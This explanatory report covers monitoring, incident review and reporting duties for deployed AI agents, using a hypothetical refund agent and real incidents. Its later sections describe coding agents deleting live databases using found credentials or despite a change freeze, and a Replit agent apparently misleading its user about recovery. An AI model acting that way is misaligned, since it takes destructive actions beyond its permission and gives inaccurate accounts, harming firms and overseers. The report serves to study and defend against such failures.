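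If a manager responds to a rising count by setting a target, such as no more than ten incidents a month, the refund team could meet it without preventing a single wrong payment. It could raise the threshold for alerts, grade borderline events as level 0, or merge several causes into one incident. Employees would also learn that the team leader doesn't welcome reports near the end of the month. All of this would take away information that the retailer needs to prevent the next incident.

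Tracking who finds each incident can reveal underreporting. Suppose that after a manager sets a target for reducing incidents, the monthly count falls from 17 to nine, but the number found by customers rises from one to four. The customers' share has risen from 6% to 44%. Customers don't know about the target and have no reason to keep quiet to protect the team.

The retailer would do better to set targets for trace coverage, recall on planted events and time to containment, which a team can't improve by reporting less. A team could still game these targets, for example by planting events that are easy to catch, so someone outside the refund team should write the events and keep the list. If managers want a target for the agent's results, they could set a limit on its wrongful payments. They could estimate these from a random sample of refunds that people outside the team check against the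 order database and the bank statement.

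## Whether current tools amount to a reliable method

So far the retailer has assembled its tracking from separate parts: an inventory, a trace store, several monitors and the planted events that test them. Vendors sell products that cover some of these parts, and an imperfect product can still be useful if its detection rate is steady. If the retailer knows that a monitor catches 70% of wrong refunds every month, it can estimate how many it is missing and plan around them. A monitor that catches 95% one month and 40% the next has nearly the same average, but its alerts are much harder to interpret.

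### Five conditions

A reliable method would have to meet five conditions, and the retailer can test each of them.

| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The method covers every agent | Search for agents in a separate way and see how many the method already covers |
| Its records match what happened | Draw payments from the ledger and look for each one in the traces |
| It checks runs against a clear boundary | Give two people the scope document and the same 50 traces, and see whether they find the same breaches |
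| The firm knows its error rates on realistic cases | Plant events in copies of the firm's own traces, and have people read a random sample of unflagged runs |
| Its results hold after the model changes | Repeat the tests with each new model version |

In the test with two people, high agreement can occur by chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a formal check with an AI judge on whether each of 1,917 traces supported the agent's answer. The two agreed in 77.6% of cases. But the formal check approved 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%, so random verdicts at those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. Two reviewers who each pass 99 refund traces in 100 would agree on 98% of them by chance. To reduce chance agreement, about half of the 50 test traces should contain a breach.

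### What the main products cover

The main kinds of product are trace viewers, security monitoring, agent registries and governance suites. Governance suites combine inventories, policies, approvals and documents for auditors. The assessments in the table are based on the information each kind of product normally handles, so a particular product may do better.

| Condition | Trace viewers | Security monitoring | Agent registries | Governance suites |
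|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent | Only agents that someone has connected | Agents that use monitored accounts, computers or networks | Their main purpose, but often limited to one vendor's platform | Agents that staff declare or connected systems report |
| Accurate records | Good for the steps of a run, weak on whether money moved | Good for logins and connections, weak on the content of a run | No records of runs | Mostly copies of what other systems and staff supply |
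| Clear boundary | The firm has to write the checks | Covers permissions, which can be wider than the authorised scope | Can store the scope but not test runs against it | Can store the scope and who approved it |
| Known error rates | Depend on the checks that the firm adds | May exist for intrusions, but those don't apply to wrong refunds | None, because a registry doesn't examine runs | Depend on the monitors that the firm connects |
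| Model changes | Can show the version, but someone has to repeat the tests | Fixed access rules still work, but the usual pattern of behaviour may shift | Can show which agents a change affects, if the entries are current | Can prompt a new review, if someone reports the change |

The $89 refund for a stranger's blender shows how these gaps combine. A trace viewer would show the mismatch between the sender's and buyer's names to anyone who opened that run. Security monitoring would record an authorised account reading an order, the registry would list the agent correctly, and the governance suite would hold an approved scope document. The retailer could have all four products and still miss the refund, unless it had written a check that compares the sender with the buyer.

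Huo and colleagues report that trace viewers such as LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize AI and Maxim AI show an agent's steps but are poorly integrated with the software that programmers use for automated tests. An engineer might spot the split coffee-machine refund in the viewer and fix the prompt, but no automated test would check for the same fault in the next model version. The researchers also found no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, so teams decide for themselves when they have done enough.

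### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI is the broadest survey of the problem. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it would mean for the refund agent |
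|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether it still decides claims as intended |
| Operational | Whether the platform is running and responding on time |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand its emails |
| Security | Whether a customer can manipulate it with text in a complaint |
| Compliance | Whether its refusals follow consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its decisions harm some groups of customers more than others |

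Four of the findings concern reliability. Participants had no agreed standards for judging a monitoring method. They didn't know which commercial tools they could trust, and one asked, "Has anyone assessed them?" They were often unsure what to measure, and some had no plan for handling the anomalies a monitor found.

Other findings help explain why a firm can't easily buy a ready-made solution. Participants complained that each use needs its own metrics, which makes it hard to build a common platform. They also lacked good sets of correct answers to compare a system's output with. For refunds, the ledger and the order database provide some of those answers, but no database records whether a photograph shows the customer's kettle. Participants also mentioned the cost of monitoring, a shortage of qualified staff and the risk to users' privacy. They struggled to answer questions such as who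 should monitor, how often, and who should fix the problems found.

NIST's summary, *New Report*, calls AI monitoring "a vast and fragmented space". The research collected practitioners' views and published work, and did not test any tools. The participants' doubts are good evidence that many experts lacked methods they trusted in spring 2025, but they don't show that a particular product fails or that the tools haven't improved since.

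### Tests of automated trace reading

Benchmarks come closer to measuring what tools can do. In a typical test, people mark the errors in a set of traces, and an AI model then tries to find them. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), an early example, uses 148 traces of agents that researched questions or repaired software. Four experts marked 841 errors in these traces, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each trace. The models had to give the type of each error and the step where it occurred. Three of the eight models could not process the software traces because the traces were too long.

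Who&When, also from 2025, contains 184 failed tasks carried out by teams of agents. For each one, a tool has to name the agent responsible and the step that made the task fail. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on the part of the benchmark with hand-built teams.

Several groups published better methods in 2026. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) had a model assess each step separately and added checks of the whole run. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 methods, including simple rules and eleven AI judges, on several tasks. Other papers, including *BLADE* (2026), *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *ASCon* (2026), concentrated on finding the source of a failure. The table gives their best results, which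 can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different sets of runs.

| Source | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Type and step of each error in TRAIL | 18.3% on research traces, 5.0% on software traces |
| Madvil and colleagues | The same | 61.6% and 63.8% |
| *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* | Source of a failure, Who&When, hand-built teams (GPT-4o only) | Right agent 59.8%, right step 6.9% |
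| Zhao and colleagues | Decisive step, Who&When, automatically generated teams | 45.2% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | Source of a failure, two sets of runs | Right agent 72.3%, right step 50.0% |
| *BLADE* | Source of a failure, five sets of runs | Right agent 66.8%, right step 57.6% |
| *ASCon* | Source of a failure, in code, maths and agent tasks | Right agent 81.6%, right step 63.9% |

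Much of the improvement on TRAIL comes from how the model reads the trace. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, scored 14.6% and 1.4% when it read whole traces at once, against 61.6% and 63.8% inside the step-by-step method. But the researchers work for Deepchecks, which was testing its own product, and they describe the score as precision, the share of reported errors that matched a marked one. A tool could score well on precision while missing most of the 841 errors. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes the same TRAIL score as recall, the share of marked errors that a tool finds. Anyone comparing two vendors' TRAIL results should check whether each vendor calculated precision or recall.

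Current tools may be better at finding the source of the refund agent's failures than the results suggest, because the agent works alone. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of a newer version of Who&When because tools already solved nearly all of them. However, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that GPT-4o never picked the exact step in 143 TRAIL traces, while a rule that always chose the middle step was right in 10% of the research traces and 3% of the software traces. GPT-4o is old, and in this test it saw only each step's name, status and attributes.

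#### Telling bad runs from good ones

In Who&When, the tool starts with a run known to have failed. The retailer's main problem is the earlier step of finding about 50 bad runs among 100,000. Zhao and colleagues tested how well methods could separate failed from successful runs after they had finished. They measured the chance that a method would rate a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored 0.850 on software repairs but only 0.665 on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to buy a general detector for refund complaints.

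Detectors do much better when they have specific things to check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and planted faults in correct runs. A fairly small AI model that checked each step caught every fault of four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6%, or 3,600 a month for the refund agent.

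Sanayei and colleagues tested a more elaborate checker, called Sauron, on the work of a personal-assistant agent. It searches the trace and the final state of the agent's files and accounts, and a separate component checks each claim against its source before the claim can support a verdict. Sauron caught 97% of planted failures and flagged 2% of clean runs. A simpler judge that read only the agent's reply graded the same agent's work far less accurately, which fits the retailer's experience that a confident email is weak evidence.

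Checking Sauron's 100 main test episodes with the strongest model cost about $298, or about $3 each. Refund runs are much shorter, but even at 30 cents each, checking them all would cost the retailer $30,000 a month. Sauron also needs a list of criteria for each task, which averaged 26 criteria in this test, so it can't replace a written scope.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Sauron's 2% false alarm rate would produce about 2,000 false alerts a month at the retailer, compared with 49 true ones. False alarms hardly mattered in the test because it had equal numbers of clean and faulty runs.

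Planted faults can also make a tool look better than it is. Mohammadi showed the same model only the customer's request and the final reply, which the faults had left unchanged, so the model had no way to detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, because it flagged the same share of clean runs. A buyer should therefore ask for the false alarm rate on the same runs without the planted faults.

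Zhao and colleagues found a flaw in their own data. In one of their tests, a tool must find permissions that an agent doesn't need. In one of the six sources, the needed permission always came first in the list, so a rule based only on the order found all 510 unneeded permissions without a mistake. Human labels can also be inconsistent. Madvil and colleagues show that TRAIL's experts sometimes blamed a malformed request on the model that wrote it and sometimes on the tool that received it, so a checker could lose points for choosing the equally sensible alternative.

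Even an accurate score may become unreliable when the agent changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that an AI judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads, so a firm can't generally assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another. The paper's method has not yet been tested with live judges. The same problem can arise when the retailer moves its refund agent to a new model version, because the new version may write longer traces or make different mistakes. The paper recommends checking a random sample of runs by hand, and the retailer should draw a new sample after every switch.

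None of these results comes from an independent test of a commercial monitoring product. Deepchecks and Scale AI, where most of Sauron's creators work, tested their own systems, and the other studies mostly tested research methods and general-purpose models. A product may work very well for refunds, but the retailer can't learn that from a benchmark on software repairs. It could ask the vendor for a trial on its own traces, with planted events that the vendor hasn't seen.

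### Is partial detection good enough?

Monitoring can be useful without detecting every incident. Computer security teams miss some intrusions, yet firms with such teams are clearly safer than firms without them. Hugging Face, for example, didn't prevent the July attack, but its own monitoring detected it.

The comparison has limits. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that security teams had decades to develop shared tools and standards, yet 71% of analysts in security centres report burnout. A security team can also recognise many attacks by signs common to all firms, such as known malicious software. There is no shared list of signs for a refund that a particular store shouldn't have paid. Still, the comparison shows that a firm can use a monitor that misses some problems, provided it has other defences and knows roughly how many the monitor misses.

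For some harms, a firm can do much better. The check that a refund goes to the person who complained meets all five conditions. If the retailer puts it in the payment code, it covers every agent that pays through that code, including agents nobody has listed. It uses the order database instead of the agent's account of what it did, the rule is clear, and staff can count how often it stops a legitimate customer. A new model version doesn't affect it. The retailer can rely on the check for this one harm, though it does nothing about misleading emails or false claims.

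Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend monitoring agents according to risk, which they say few firms do because engineering budgets determine what gets monitored. If the retailer divides 40 hours of monthly review time equally among 18 agents, each gets just over two hours. If it spends 30 of those hours on the three agents that can move money, each of the three gets ten. It would then miss more errors in meeting summaries, which is a sensible tradeoff. But the retailer probably has at least six agents that aren't on its list, and it can't assign those to a risk tier until it finds them.

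### Restricting agents instead

A more radical reply is that firms should spend less on watching agents and more on limiting what agents can do. The case for limits has grown stronger as agents have become able to do more. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of agents' tools that can act, for example by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

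Their objection that limits work only against predicted failures is partly right. To set the $200 cap, the retailer had to predict that the agent might overpay, but not how or why. The retailer could also cap the total paid each day. The agent normally pays about $135,000 a day, but a fault that made it pay $200 on every complaint would raise that to $660,000. A daily limit of $200,000 would prevent most of the excess, whatever caused the fault.

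Limits are weaker against harm that looks like ordinary work. The 500 refunds for worn-out kettles cost about $4,600 a day, well within any limit that would let the agent do its job. A cap on payments also wouldn't stop the agent from emailing dangerous advice. The retailer could have staff approve every refund, but approval fatigue would soon set in.

It can also be hard to decide which permissions an agent needs. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, flagging every permission as unneeded scored 0.601 on a measure combining precision and recall, while automated rules scored 0.654 and the best AI judge scored 0.695. A person can work out the permissions for an agent with four tools in an afternoon, but a firm with 1,000 agents would want software that does much better than flagging everything. Agents also sometimes get past their limits, as OpenAI's did in July, so someone has to monitor the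 limits too.

A firm with little money should tighten permissions first. A payment cap works fully as soon as the firm sets it, while a monitor needs test events, reviewers and regular checks before anyone knows how much it catches. The firm can then aim its monitoring at what the limits can't prevent, such as bad judgement and misleading text.

### How strong a claim the evidence supports

Firms can reliably detect or prevent specific errors that leave a mark in business records, such as a payment to the wrong person. The benchmarks give no reason to think a general method is impossible, since some scores rose sharply within about a year.

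No one has publicly shown that any of the tools or methods described here meets all five conditions across a firm's whole set of agents. The evidence is weakest for unlisted agents, error rates on the firm's own work, and results after a model change. An independent test on real traces from several firms, repeated after a model update, could change this conclusion. Until someone publishes such a test, the retailer should treat a vendor's detection rate as a reason to run a trial, and keep using its own measured recall to estimate how many incidents it misses.

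## Reviewing and reporting incidents

An alert only shows people where to look. Someone then has to stop the harm, find out why it happened and change something so that it doesn't recur. In the example of the unclear sentence about "faulty appliances" in the refund policy, the statistical monitor has just raised an alert after a week with 600 kettle refunds instead of the usual 100.

### From the alert to the evidence

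The review starts with triage, a quick decision about whether an event is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. The reviewer should check the business records before accepting anybody's account. For example, a user of Railway, which hosts software and databases, reported on its support forum that the company's AI agent had erased a live database (danniel-porto, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot replied that the changes had never taken effect, since the screenshots showed them as "discarded". Checking the database itself would be more reliable than trusting either message.

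The reviewer opens ten of the 600 kettle refunds. Eight are for kettles that customers had used for a year or more, so about 500 of the payments were probably wrong. That makes it a level 3 incident, and the case goes to a manager.

The retailer can send the kettle complaints to staff and leave the rest to the agent, instead of stopping the agent entirely. It receives about 3,300 complaints a day, and at five minutes each, staff would need 275 hours a day to handle them all. About 100 of the complaints concern kettles, and one employee could handle those in a shift. If nobody knew which complaints the fault affected, or if the agent had bypassed a refusal, the retailer should disable the payment key at once.

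Either of the two people named in the agent's inventory entry should be able to pause it without asking anyone. Only the manager can then approve a restart. Pausing it by mistake for an hour delays about 140 customers, most of whom expect to wait days for their money. A fault that paid $200 on every complaint would cost about $28,000 in the same hour, five times the normal amount.

The retailer should then save the evidence before anyone restarts the agent, edits its prompt or installs an update. Rewriting the unclear sentence is tempting, but the reviewers need the old text to test whether it caused the refunds. They should copy:

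- the traces of the affected runs, plus a few hundred ordinary ones for comparison, to a place where the six-month deletion doesn't reach them
- the prompt, the refund policy, the platform's settings and the exact model version
- the ledger entries and order records as they stand
- the permissions of each credential, before anyone revokes it
- the agent's conversation, before anyone asks it to explain itself.

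The retailer should also ask the platform vendor and the developer on the same day to keep their logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers could arrange for Anthropic or OpenAI to store nothing. A firm with such an agreement gains privacy but has to rely on its own records.

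Once the evidence is safe, the reviewers can reconstruct what happened by putting the steps in order and marking each one as recorded, inferred or unknown. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template for incident reports asks for an "end date" without defining it, so it could mean the day the firm fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The retailer should record both dates, along with the dates of the first wrong refund and the first alert.

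### Finding causes

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from methods for investigating human error, including one from aviation. In an incident, as they describe it, system and contextual factors make an error by the agent more likely, and the error leads to the harm. The table applies their three categories to the kettles.

| Category | What it covers | Possible cause of the kettle refunds | Records needed to test it |
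|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model with its tools) | The platform cut off the end of the refund policy before sending it to the model | System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information that the agent receives in use | The new sentence has two reasonable readings | Refund policy, complaints, retrieved records; tool versions, permissions, results and errors |
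| Cognitive errors | Faults in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out an action | The model treated "faulty" as including "worn out" | Reasoning where available; the model's responses and actions, with times |

Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive errors" only to sort observable faults, not to suggest that agents have human minds. The four kinds need different repairs. If the model never used the delivery date, the error was in observation, and the retailer could put the date at the top of the order record. If the model used the date but applied the wrong rule, the retailer should rewrite the rule.

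The categories can overlap. The refund policy is a system factor because it is part of the agent's standing instructions, but it is also contextual because it defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the category that best helps to find a remedy.

The framework barely covers the firm itself. The aviation method has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation's practices, but the framework's three categories centre on the agent. The retailer should add its own procedures as a fourth category, because after the kettle incident it also needs to know why an employee could change the refund policy without testing it. There is also little evidence that the framework works. The paper's one case study, of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data, relied on public information and identified only possible causes.

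#### Why a rerun may not reproduce the fault

If an investigator runs the agent again on the same complaint and it makes the right decision, the agent may still have been at fault the first time, because a model normally chooses its words with some randomness. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact model version, the temperature (a setting that controls how much the output varies) and the random seed (a number that fixes the random choices). Customers may not be able to set the seed on a hosted model. Even when they can, tiny rounding differences between servers can change a word, which can then change the rest of the output.

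If a fault occurs in one run out of 50, ten reruns have an 82% chance of showing nothing:

0.98^10 ≈ 82%

The investigator would need 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

The agent's environment may also have changed since the error. An order that had no refunds that day may now have one, or the vendor may have edited its part of the prompt. The investigator can solve the first problem by using stored tool results, but only the vendor can undo its edit. Even a rerun that reproduces the fault doesn't identify the cause. To find it, the investigator has to change one thing at a time, as in the replays of the coffee-machine run.

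### Changes and checks

The reviewers should prefer changes that don't depend on the model's judgement. A clearer sentence in the policy will probably prevent most of the kettle refunds, but the retailer could also have its payment code send staff any claim made more than 30 days after delivery, which would work however the model read the policy. For the fourth category, it could require a second employee to approve each policy change after running it on 50 old complaints with known answers. The reviewers should also give every change they choose an owner and a date.

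To check the new wording, the retailer can replay 200 stored complaints about worn-out kettles. If the agent refunds none of them, the true rate of wrong refunds could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the rule of three. The retailer should also replay 200 complaints about kettles that arrived broken, because stricter wording could lead the agent to refuse people who are owed money. Over the next month, the weekly number of kettle refunds should fall back to about 100. Someone outside the refund team should close the incident only after all of these checks pass.

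That person should also run the review. She needs an engineer who can read the traces, an employee who has decided refunds by hand and knows what the right answers were, and the agent's owner, who knows what changed and when. A lawyer should join if personal data may have reached the wrong people or a reporting deadline may apply. In a small firm, two people could handle the review, as long as at least one of them didn't set up the agent.

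#### Why reviews need both a schedule and triggers

The monthly review, held on the first Monday, covers problems that don't set off an alarm, such as a slow rise in the share of claims paid, overdue repairs, and level 0 events that nobody has read. If reviews took place only after incidents, an agent whose monitors had failed would never be reviewed.

A fixed date can also come too late. If the agent moves to a new model version the day after a review, it completes about 100,000 runs before the next. The retailer should therefore also hold a review after any of these events:

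| Trigger | Question for the review |
|---|---|
| New model version | Do old complaints with known answers still get the same decisions? |
| New tool or wider permission | What is the most damage the agent could now do, and which rule forbids it? |
| New prompt or refund policy | Which claims would the agent now decide differently? |
| Notice from the developer or vendor | Did the agent use the affected version, and from what date? |
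| Serious incident at another firm | Could the same thing happen here? |

### A coding agent deletes a live database

PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental businesses, had such an incident on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its founder published a long account about 30 hours later, and the vendor that hosted the database published its own in response.

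According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into login details that didn't match. It found an access token (a digital key) in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a request to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

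The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that Railway later recovered the recent data.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed rules it said it had broken and attributed the deletion to an unchecked guess that only the test system would be affected. News reports called this a confession. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the model's own diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable. The model wrote this explanation after the deletion, in answer to a question, so it is at best a hypothesis about the cause. One of the rules it quoted also covered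 only commands to git, a tool for managing versions of code, so read literally it didn't forbid deleting a storage volume.

With the framework of Ezell and colleagues, the public record looks like this.

| Category | What the statements support | What remains open | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Written safety rules did not prevent the deletion | Whether Cursor's separate guardrail against destructive commands was on, and whether it examined this request | Cursor's settings, system prompt and scaffolding logs |
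| Contextual factors | A token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains gave access to the whole account, and Railway's interface deleted the volume at once | Whether the test and live systems shared the volume | The token's permissions, Railway's request log, a list of the systems that used the volume |
| Cognitive errors | The agent deleted storage to solve a login problem, which nobody had asked it to do | Whether the model had treated the volume as test data or never checked | The model's reasoning and outputs from before the deletion |

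#### Where the two accounts differ

Crane wrote that Railway had no way to limit a token to one environment or resource. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and says a project token can be limited to one environment. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, since a narrower token apparently existed, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that could change web domains without also being able to delete storage. A reviewer could settle this by creating each kind of token and trying both actions on a test project.

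Crane also believed the deletion had destroyed the backups, but Abdelwahab writes that it made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. Crane wrote before the recovery, when Railway had not yet been able to tell him whether it could restore anything.

Both men have a stake in how the incident is explained. Crane had already contacted lawyers, and he blamed his vendors far more than his own company. Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's other products for agents. Neither account explains why a powerful token was in a file that the agent could read, although PocketOS was the only party that could have removed it. When critics suggested that he had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Firms therefore have reason to search for such tokens before an agent finds them.

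#### What changed afterwards

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware also reports that Railway extended the delay to those requests. This is a good fix because it doesn't depend on which model sends the request or why. PocketOS could also keep a backup with another company, and should restore it to a test system every few months to make sure it works.

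Switching to a newer model would be a weak fix. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data.

An agent's account of the damage is no more reliable than its account of the cause. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's live database, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then appeared to mislead him by saying that a rollback to an earlier state wouldn't work. After a deletion, a firm should ask the hosting company what it can recover and try the restore itself before giving up on the data.

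### Legal duties to outsiders

The rental businesses needed to hear from PocketOS immediately, whatever the law required, because their customers were already at the counter. Legal duties depend on what the agent does, where it operates and who built it.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for deployers apply to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* explains that a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its intended purpose is in one of eight sensitive areas. Unlike the refund agent, an agent that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs would probably be high-risk, since employment is one of the eight areas.

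If the retailer bought such an agent, Article 26 would require it to monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people. It would have to keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If it had reason to think the agent posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it would have to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

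Article 73 makes the provider responsible for the formal report. Sidhu and colleagues list deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

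The retailer could be the provider. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name, including for in-house use. If the retailer built the hiring agent on a rented model, it would probably have the duties of both provider and deployer, so it couldn't leave the report to the company that trained the model.

These requirements are not urgent yet. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the obligations for sensitive uses such as employment to December 2, 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Systems already in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that expects to keep an older agent outside the rules should therefore carefully record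 any changes to the agent's design.

#### California, New York and other rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than an ordinary deployer could afford. The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also applies to developers of such models and uses California's definition of an incident. A retailer that rents one of these models does not become its developer. Much of both laws concerns model weights and safety tests, which the developers control.

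A retailer is much more likely to have to report under data protection law. If the refund agent emailed one European customer's order details to another, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could require a report within 72 hours.

Some sectors have stricter rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers information technology incidents generally, so failures caused by AI agents are not exempt. But some agent errors don't clearly fit its definitions. If an agent with a valid login pays the wrong person while every system works normally, the bank has to decide whether this harmed its data or payment services as the law defines it. The bank should settle such questions in advance, because it may have only hours to report.

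| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days after learning of the incident, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | 72 hours |
| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the personal data | 72 hours after learning of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
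| DORA | Financial firm with a major incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it; an update within 72 hours of that notice; a final report a month after the update |

Most of these periods begin when a company learns of an incident or classifies it. The triage record should therefore include both times and the name of the person who decided whether a duty applied.

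### Contracts, certificates and insurance

The retailer needs some records that only its vendors have, and it is easier to agree on access before anything goes wrong. For the refund agent, the contract with the platform vendor should cover:

- full traces in a format that the retailer can export, and a promise to stop deleting them when the retailer asks
- 30 days' notice before the vendor changes the model, its own part of the prompt or a safety filter, with an exception for urgent security fixes
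- notice within a fixed number of days of any incident that could affect the agent, including the versions and dates concerned
- a named contact for investigations, and a deadline for saying what data the vendor can recover
- the same notices from the developer, passed on by the vendor.

The clause on recovery would have helped PocketOS, as Crane was still waiting for a yes or no after 30 hours. DORA already requires several such terms in financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers. Suppliers must help with incidents for free or at a price agreed beforehand, and those that support a critical function must also accept inspections and audits.

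A small retailer can't set a large vendor's terms, but it can compare vendors' standard terms before it buys and favour a vendor that lets customers export traces and pin a model version. If no vendor offers enough, the retailer should limit the agent to actions that the retailer can check using its own ledger.

Certificates may save a buyer some of this work. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for them. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It requires plans for handling failures and logs of the agent's activity, and certification also involves repeated technical tests. A vendor that has passed has at least shown an outsider that it keeps logs. But the certificate, like a developer's tests, can't cover a refund policy that the retailer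 writes afterwards. It would also be more useful to buyers if AIUC or its insurers published how often certified agents cause losses.

Insurance can pay for harm that reviews don't prevent, but a firm's existing policy may not cover it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The retailer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers wrong payments by an agent, and how soon it must report a claim. Its incident records, which show 17 incidents in 100,000 runs and the loss from each, would give an insurer some basis for setting a price, and the traces could later support a claim.

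### Sharing incidents with other firms

Firms can learn from one another's failures, but public databases rarely contain enough detail for this. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) is a copy of a news article about PocketOS. The article dates the deletion to Friday, April 25, although that day was a Saturday, and it was written before Railway recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. Readers can learn from these entries that such deletions happen, but they can't check what caused this one.

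Outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) therefore had experts use public information to infer the likely technical causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database. The firm that ran the agent could often replace such inferences with facts, if it was willing to share them.

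#### Why firms hold back

A firm's lawyers may fear that a written account of an incident will help someone sue. Ezell and colleagues note that the law on incident data is unclear, and that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent a firm from keeping or sharing logs. A detailed report can also show attackers where a system is weak. Publishing an account can also hurt a firm's reputation. When Crane published his to warn others, some of the replies blamed him.

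These are reasonable concerns, but they apply more to publishing the whole file than to sharing the lesson. Lawyers can direct the part of a review that deals with liability, and in many countries their advice stays confidential. The facts are harder to keep private, since a court can usually demand the logs and the ledger. Silence can also damage a firm's reputation, particularly if customers discover the incident themselves. Publicity may even have helped Crane's company. Railway recovered the data and changed its deletion rules for every customer within days, though it might have done so without the public attention.

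#### A confidential scheme

Aviation has found a way to reduce some of these fears. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about near misses and mistakes. People report to NASA partly because it has no power to punish them, and it removes names before sharing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

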